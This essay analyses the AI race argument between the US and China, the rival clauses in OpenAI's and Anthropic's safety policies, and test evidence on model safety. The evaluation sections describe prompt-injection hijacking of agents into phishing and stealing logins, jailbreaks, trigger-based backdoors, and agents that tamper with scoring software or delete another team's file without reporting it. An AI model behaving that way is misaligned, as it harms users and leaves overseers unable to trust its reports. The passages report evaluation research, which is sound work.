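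This is evidence about whether the companies meant what they said, more than about whether the danger exists, since a greedy executive can still be right about it. Buying computing power for the next decade does not contradict a plan to advance more slowly, although it is harder to reconcile with a plan to stop. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost." A critic could call both delays token because they are short, but they still count against Ma's prediction.

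Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), reports that Chinese developers were also dismissive, regarding the American alarm as hypocrisy, and that people in China see fear of losing control of AI as a purely American problem. The incidents that had alarmed Americans that summer did involve American companies' agents. But a danger that comes from capable agents will also arise in China if Chinese developers succeed in matching them.

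The replies in December came from China's research establishment and were more about policy than motives. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace of development to depend on evidence and the market. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

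Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that the leading developers might not know in advance when one of their models would exceed its limits. If they don't, Gao's proposed rule, which applies only to systems that can exceed their limits, will often take effect too late. In Faisal's account, nobody on the panel argued that American developers were less careful than Chinese ones, so Gao's case for continuing, like Trump's, does not depend on a rival's carelessness.

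The table sets out what each speaker claimed, using the six premises of the full argument.

| Speaker | Premise asserted | Evidence given | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | None about a rival | His judgment of the whole field, including OpenAI | Safety |
| Bessent | The rival will continue whatever we do, and no alternative to continuing exists | None | Power |
| Amodei | The rival is less careful, and its lead would be dangerous | None in the passage on Chinese practices | Safety, then power |
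| Altman and Musk | None about a rival | None | Safety |
| Trump | Speed keeps the rival from leading | The present American lead | Power |
| Johnson | Speed keeps the rival from leading | None reported | Power and markets |
| Guo | None | None | Power |
| Global Times analysts | None; they question the Americans' motives | Anthropic's finances, new models | Markets and power |
| Gao | None | None reported | Development |

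Only Amodei asserted that a rival is less careful, and he was asking for a slower pace. Nobody argued that going faster would improve safety more than it would harm it, which is the premise that advocates of speed most need.

### Faults that recur

People on several sides made the same mistakes, such as judging a country by one or two companies. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models that opened with the history of Chinese telecoms equipment in American networks. "Huawei and ZTE followed that path," the chairmen wrote, meaning that cheap products had spread before Washington understood the danger, and removing them had cost billions. The comparison is a reasonable warning about dependence but poor evidence about the safety practices of AI developers, which are different companies making a different product. A customer can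 also run an open-weight model on its own machines without any connection to the maker. Global Times made a similar mistake when it inferred the motives of a whole American industry mainly from Anthropic's finances.

Speakers also compare their own side's intentions with the other side's record. Global Times judged American companies by their contracts and share sales, but for China it quoted the Foreign Ministry's hope for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all." A fair comparison would have used either deals or declarations for both countries. Amodei's sentence has a similar flaw, though it compares what American companies are trying to prevent with a forecast of what Chinese companies will do, not with their record.

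Policymakers can treat a lack of evidence as grounds for accusing a rival. The House committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." This is true, because a developer can train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, and it is a good reason for more thorough tests. But it is equally true of American models. If evaluators dismiss clean results for Chinese models, no test can ever clear one. American officers reasoned the same way about missiles that satellites had failed to find.

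Literal silence is also weak evidence of what a rival believes or does about safety. Five days after Amodei's essay, Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, criticized two of Amodei's supporters because "neither Altman nor Musk has said a word since" to defend the idea from Trump's attack. By the end of November, Altman had published a long essay on the subject. People stay silent for many reasons, including a wish not to quarrel with a president. Similarly, a rival that has published no safety policy may have no precautions or may have precautions it hasn't published.

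The most consequential fault is to go straight from a claim about the rival to a conclusion about one's own speed. Bessent did this when he said that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters." Taken literally, this means that staying ahead would justify any loss of safety at home, and it leaves no reason to look for alternatives. In September, Amodei claimed that Chinese projects were careless and drew a cautious conclusion from that, while Bessent called for speed without mentioning carelessness. Someone who heard both could easily combine Amodei's premise and Bessent's conclusion into an argument that neither man had made.

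### The case against race rhetoric

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments have used the AI race as a general argument against regulation. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety rules so that its AI industry can win. He thinks this belief rests on three false promises: that a lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that it strengthens national security.

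His evidence on the first is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Qi cites a Stanford figure of 2.7% for 2026, which suggests that the gap has stayed small. These figures compare released models on public tests, so they leave out anything the leading companies have not released, and a small difference in scores can hide a larger difference on hard tasks. Even so, they make it difficult to claim that a few months without safety rules would produce a lasting advantage.

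Abiri is less convincing on innovation. He points out that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and that environmental standards helped create the market for electric cars. Some rules do work like that, but others slow developers down on purpose, such as Amodei's November proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. Defenders of such rules have to argue that the delay is worthwhile. On security, Abiri argues that weak rules at home would leave dangerous capabilities, including the ability to make biological weapons, within reach of the country's enemies. This is a stronger objection to the race argument than the point about innovation, because an enemy can misuse an American model without building one.

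In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can start a real race and makes cooperation on safety harder by casting other countries as enemies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that claims of a Chinese sprint to AGI went well beyond the evidence, and that the Chinese government seemed more interested in spreading AI through its economy.

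That was a reasonable reading in 2025, but Lin's report from September 2026 describes a country doing all it can to overtake the United States. Either Ó hÉigeartaigh underestimated Chinese ambitions or the rhetoric he warned about helped create them. The sequence of events fits both explanations, and Chinese companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to catch up.

Bauschard adds that people who call for a lead rarely specify what it would consist of. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories. A lead would change the military balance only if it gave one side a particular advantage in capability that lasted long enough to use. A large lead could also provoke an attack instead of deterring one. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American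 companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the inference that China is a threat abroad because its government is authoritarian. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, who are the most likely victims of its AI. Repression at home indeed does not prove plans for conquest, but a government's accountability at home has some effect on what it can do abroad unchecked. The essay gives better grounds for rejecting a careless inference than for worrying less about China.

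#### What the critics have to answer

Competition is real, and a developer that slows down alone can lose its place without making anyone safer. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Its signatories work for the companies concerned and were asking for restraint, so they had little reason to invent the pressure. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai summarize an Anthropic report that reaches the same conclusion. A pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint, verifiable pause by leading laboratories in several countries. Even Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

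Gao's remarks in December are also evidence for Bessent's prediction. Gao, a senior Chinese adviser, was asked in effect whether China should slow down, and he said it should not. But he was rejecting a proposal from American executives that the American president had already rejected. His answer is good evidence that China will not pause alone or on Anthropic's advice, but weak evidence about how it would respond if the American government offered to pause too. Bessent's prediction does not distinguish between these cases. The distinction is important for policy because negotiation is warranted if China would match American restraint, but not if it would exploit it.

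The claim that China will continue regardless also conflicts with what many of the same people believe about Chinese progress. Anthropic says in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in American chip controls and the copying of American models through distillation. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If this is right, Chinese developers depend partly on American ones, and slower frontier development in America would slow them too. How much depends on how far talent and Chinese chips could make up the difference.

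### Who gains from a slowdown

Calls for restraint can also serve the speaker's interests. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but says every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing that he wants governments to require of its competitors. Karpf especially doubts evaluators who would work inside the companies. He compares them to the accountants who approved Enron's books, because they would depend on the company's goodwill and might hope to be hired by it at several times their salary. Banking supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the law requires it. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, which answers part of this objection.

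David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, and pointed out that a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack could already face enormous claims for damages. If a company's unreleased models were so frightening, he wrote, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls for collective restraint without slowing down, and the delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in November partly answered it. Trump was suspicious for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. The two objections conflict, because the same rules can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them.

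Scholars at Fudan University take a more measured view, treating Amodei's proposals as policy recommendations that also build Anthropic's credibility with investors and strengthen its market position. These commercial benefits do not make his arguments false.

The people who oppose a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips AI developers use. Developers would buy those chips less urgently if they slowed down. Global Times ended its exposé of American motives by promoting Chinese open-weight models, which it reported made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) calls on the United States and China to make safety a shared priority. Hyams is outside the industry but sits on the board of a political committee that supports limits on AI. Musk signed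 a public call for a pause in 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

A company's actions when restraint costs it money are more informative than who would profit from its proposals. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote during the September dispute that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Outsiders can partly trace lobbying. According to Guancha's summary, Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for stronger regulation but has said clearly that it will oppose any policy it thinks would give China a chance to overtake the United States. That exception could be narrow or could cover almost any rule that slows Anthropic down, depending on how the company applies it.

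## What do AI companies' own safety policies say about rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules about competitors in their safety frameworks. Politicians who warn of a careless rival rarely explain what evidence would change their minds, but a company writing a policy has to state when a rival's conduct matters and what the company will then do. The two companies chose opposite approaches for cases where nobody knows how careful the rival is.

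Both policies use marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to the risk that other developers' systems already create. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI model without safeguards creates a 10% chance of a disaster, and that each further model like it adds only 1 percentage point because criminals can already use the first. Five such models create a 14% chance. Each of the five developers can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would cut the total by only 1 point, but if all five did so, the danger would disappear. A marginal-risk argument can therefore be correct for every developer while the total risk stays high.

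### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing danger, until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model with "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of danger, OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well.

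Section 4.3 contains an exception for the case where another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
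- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This exception applies only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards and OpenAI keeps stronger ones.

Doing better than a careless rival is a low standard. If safeguards were scored out of 10, and OpenAI normally required an 8 while the rival had a 2, a 3 would satisfy the third condition. Only the first condition would prevent such a drop, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that one. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can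 review the decision, and the board can reverse it. No outsider has to agree that the rival is careless, although the public acknowledgment gives outsiders a chance to object afterwards.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. It assesses that risk by reviewing those models and any public evidence of their safeguards, and the framework does not require rigorous confirmation at this stage. The group could therefore accept moderate safeguards because a rival has already increased the risk. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarize or redact it, so outsiders might never learn that a rival affected the decision. The group may also underestimate the safeguards of a rival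 that has published nothing about them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment," partly because of how it treats the level of assurance, or how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, OpenAI may never need its exception to the rules, because it can already interpret them generously.

### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment

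Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In October 2024 the company described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a result that is bad for everyone. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused to work on safety while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it expects to do regardless of other companies from what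 it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

Like the "calculated bet" in Claude's constitution, this reasoning supports continuing, not going faster. Anthropic names no careless developer and gives no evidence about any, because it is describing a situation that might arise: "Although this situation has not yet arisen, it looks likely enough that we want ..." Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes this sentence.

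For some dangers the change makes little practical difference. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want help making known biological or chemical weapons, and it expects to keep meeting its recommendations for that risk. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is much wider for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system have a strong argument that not even the most powerful states or the developer's own chief executive could steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development, tests of how its models behave, and published reports with some outside review. It expects to lead the industry in these practices but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

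OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how far a rival's behavior can change what they count as dangerous. OpenAI asks whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If they had instead used whatever was on the market at the time, each careless release would have made the next dangerous model seem to add less danger, and eventually no model would have counted as dangerous.

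### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic put its three commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix. Two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

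| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make the same kind of argument | To delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
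| A competitor has a better precaution | Strong evidence that the precaution is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the first scenario, Anthropic would use a lead to make its technology safer, as defenders of racing hope a careful developer will. But Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, while it may resume as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A general impression that Anthropic is ahead, such as Karpf's judgment in September 2026 that it was winning the AI race, would not be enough to require a delay, because a competitor only a few months behind might "soon" have a similar model.

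The second scenario is demanding because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four careful competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. The chance of obtaining it about all four is only 41%. A single secretive company could therefore release Anthropic from the commitment, even if that company were as careful as the rest.

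Many plausible situations fall outside all three scenarios. For example, if one careful competitor and one careless competitor are both close behind, Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. It might copy a good precaution from the careful one, but it would not have to delay. The appendix doesn't forbid a delay, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This allows a pause but doesn't require one, so Anthropic would not break a promise by carrying on.

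Anthropic has also revised the threshold for a highly capable model, which determines when the first two commitments can apply. The July version clarifies that AI progress must actually speed up. If AI were doing much of the research, but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed, the threshold would not be met on this ground. Anthropic explains that it wants to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and steady progress might simply continue. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it will invite suspicion. Anthropic admits that the threshold has proved difficult to define.

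### When nobody knows how careful the rival is

Suppose a company has built a model that can do all of the company's AI research, but needs four more months to finish the monitoring that would make the model safe to use. Only one competitor is close to having a similar model. It will have one within weeks and has published nothing about its own monitoring.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model has Critical capability, so the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It must have them in place when it continues. It can use the exception only if it rigorously confirms that the competitor lacks comparable safeguards. The competitor's silence does not confirm this, so the company waits four months and the competitor goes first.

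Under Anthropic's policy, the company would not count as clearly in the lead, because the competitor will soon catch up. It also has no strong evidence that the competitor is safe and knows of no better precaution to copy, so the appendix does not oblige it to wait. If it goes ahead partly because the competitor would create the danger anyway, and the risk from such systems across the industry is high, it must explain in a published risk report what it knows about the competitor's capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

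The outcome changes if the company learns more about its competitor:

| What the company learns | Under OpenAI's framework | Under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It must wait | It may wait or go ahead |
| Strong evidence that the competitor can show its risks are contained | It must wait | It must wait until its own precautions are as good |
| Strong evidence that the competitor has no comparable safeguards | It may reduce its safeguards, on the three conditions | It may wait or go ahead |

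The policies lead to similar results when the evidence is good, but not when it is missing. OpenAI has to prove that a rival is careless before it can relax, while Anthropic is bound to delay only after somebody has proved that Anthropic is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Evidence is likely to be missing often. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its judgment.

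This difference would matter even if no developer were careless. Suppose two equally capable companies would both rather wait, but cannot see each other's precautions. Under OpenAI's rule, both would keep their safeguards because neither could confirm that the other was careless. Under Anthropic's rule, neither would have to wait, since neither would be clearly ahead or know that the other was safe. Each might then carry on for fear that the other will.

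But if the competitor is careless and hides it well, a careful company following OpenAI's rule would wait four months while a dangerous one took the lead. Whether this is worse than two careful companies rushing each other depends on the quantities in the break-even condition, especially how much more dangerous the careless company would be and how much danger haste would add.

Neither rule gives a company a good commercial reason to look for evidence that its rivals are careful. OpenAI could gain some freedom by finding a careless rival, and Anthropic could lose some by finding that all its rivals were safe. Anthropic's policy does give competitors a reason to be open about their safety practices, since they could oblige Anthropic to match them by jointly proving that they are careful. But a competitor that discloses its practices gains nothing from this if another competitor does not.

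The comparison is less favorable to OpenAI in two other respects. Its exception lets OpenAI reduce safeguards it would otherwise require because a rival has been careless, whereas each scenario in Anthropic's appendix can only add to Anthropic's precautions. OpenAI's strict rule also depends on the company's willingness to keep it, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on changes to its framework. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust, but the company still replaced its own strict rule.

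### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

Anthropic argues, in part, that a developer that stops alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. A company that expects to face the choice of whether to stop can also plan more calmly beforehand than in a crisis, with a competitor's release a week away. And a promise that a company would break under pressure may be worse than no promise, because governments and the public might rely on it.

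The weakness in this defense is that Anthropic changed its rule before the situation it feared had arisen. It could have kept its commitment to stop and added an exception for when a rival is confirmed to be careless, as OpenAI had done ten months earlier. That would have covered the dangerous case and left the commitment in force in all others. Instead, Anthropic gave itself discretion in those other cases too, including when its competitors are careful but have not proved it.

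Anthropic could reply that it would rarely be able to confirm what happens inside another company, so an exception that required proof would be useless when it was needed. But its new commitments have the same problem, because Anthropic will usually also struggle to confirm that all of its rivals are careful. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt both rules, and it does not explain why Anthropic should continue by default when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

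The new policy also makes Anthropic harder to judge from outside. Under the old commitment, an outsider could ask whether the company had a dangerous model and whether the required safeguards were in place, but now they have to assess an argument about risks, benefits and competitors. Anthropic says lists of required controls proved too rigid because nobody can specify years ahead exactly what will make a future model safe. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. An outsider may learn more from such a report than from a pass or fail, but has fewer fixed requirements to hold the company to.

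Anthropic's policy could also cause problems if other developers copy it. Anthropic proposes a form of conditional cooperation, in which it will be as careful as competitors who have shown that they are careful. This can work well, and in Grace's version of the race each side's best move is also to do what the other does. But if every developer waits for strong evidence about all the others before acting, they may never reach the safe outcome they would all prefer. Anthropic tries to avoid this by setting an example and by calling for outside bodies to judge every developer's safety case. Whether this works depends heavily on whether such bodies are created.

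### What the companies have done since

OpenAI's rule faced its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring alone was adding roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

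OpenAI did not mention a competitor's model or its exception in either announcement. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did have Critical capability, the first OpenAI model to do so, and that stronger safeguards were necessary. This is evidence that the company will accept some delay when its framework calls for it, but it is a weak test of the exception because OpenAI may have had no careless rival with a comparable model to point to.

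In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, described to reporters an urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI," according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He cited the prospect of similar models elsewhere as a reason to improve defenses quickly, not to lower OpenAI's own safeguards.

The exception may not survive in its present form. OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Axios reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, may also limit how OpenAI could use the exception. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and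 its rules for accepting risk make no exception for a less careful rival. Both sets of rules apply, because OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach when it introduced that document.

Competitors can also raise one another's standards. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel ones Anthropic had adopted, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. OpenAI didn't need proof that these rivals were careful before borrowing from them. A company can also take rivals into account without a policy clause about them. Google DeepMind (2025) added detail on how it makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability," and whoever makes those decisions can be influenced by what competitors are doing. Outsiders can check for that influence only if the company publishes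 its reasons.

If Anthropic relied on marginal risk in a decision, its risk reports should show it. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. All eight concern Anthropic's own models, precautions and analysis, and none makes a comparison with a competitor. In this part of the report, at least, Anthropic argued that its models were safe enough in themselves.

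EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have a highly capable model, and its duty to delay would depend on what it knew about its competitors.

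On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It said it wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That reason does not depend on how careful anyone else is. Anthropic had kept the right to pause in any circumstances, so the pause does not show that it had found clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals were safe. The pause is some evidence against the fear that a company would never pause without a binding duty to do so, although Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it chooses.

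## What does the evidence show about which AI developers are less safe?

In published tests, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually resist misuse better than Chinese open-weight models do. But some American models do no better than the Chinese ones, and models from the same company can differ enormously. Developers' internal practices matter more to the rival-safety argument, but there is much less evidence about them.

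### How CAISI tested Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek and four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The evaluation included two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user disguises or rewords a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.

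DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. These results fit Amodei's complaint earlier that year that DeepSeek's model had no blocks on dangerous biological information.

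Two later evaluations of Chinese models reported no tests of safeguards. In December 2025 CAISI described the capabilities and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. The size of the gap matters to anyone deciding whether there is time to slow down, but being less capable does not make a model less safe.

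CAISI returned to safeguards in July 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) were mixed:

- **Hijacking.** CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks in each case. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American models whose developers keep the weights private.
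- **Hacking.** GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.
- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

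CAISI's methods had changed since 2025, so comparing the two evaluations cannot show how much Chinese models improved. But anyone who quoted the 94% figure in late 2026 as a fact about Chinese AI was using a year-old result for one company, and a leading Chinese competitor had since done much better against known jailbreaks.

Later in July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) together tested Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build software attacks or break into a simulated company network. It was worse at these tasks than the best American models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to break into the network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, with 41 real software flaws, Kimi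 K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws.

The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. The results therefore show that Kimi K3 was willing to attack and less able to succeed than the American models. They don't show whether the American products would have refused. Willingness and ability both affect the danger. Suppose one model helps with every request for a cyberattack but succeeds only 1% of the time, while another helps with 5% of requests and succeeds half the time. The second model refuses far more often, but 2.5% of requests to it end in a successful attack, compared with 1% for the first.

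### What limits the comparison

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, but used the American models through online services with the same filters the public gets. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services could give different results, especially for safeguards.

Whether this is unfair depends on what someone wants to know. A criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, so CAISI's method is appropriate for estimating what criminals could do with it. The method even makes the Chinese models look safer than they are, because criminals could also alter the weights to remove the refusals, which CAISI did not try. But it reveals little about how carefully Z.ai protects the people who use its own service. A critic can fairly blame Z.ai for releasing a capable model that nobody can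 recall, but not for lacking filters that CAISI never tested.

The choice of American models also affects the comparison. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also make models, some of which do much worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on other safety tests. The comparison is useful for someone choosing between GLM-5.2 and the leading American products, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese developers in general are less careful than American ones.

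The U.S. government, which runs CAISI, also has a stake in the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the DeepSeek evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so those models' faults are likely to get official attention.

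There are still good reasons to take the measurements seriously. CAISI explained in detail how it tested GLM-5.2 and published results that did not support Lutnick's message, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The British institute, which answers to a different government, shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 results. Political interests are more likely to have influenced CAISI's choice of models and questions, and officials' descriptions of the results, than the figures themselves.

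### Differences within a country

Gray Swan, an American AI security startup, tests models from both countries. In December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its results. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

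The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several, American and Chinese | 16.6% to 44.1% |
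| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the best and worst American models is 62 percentage points, and Google's models alone span most of it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave, and its country of origin is likely to be a worse one.

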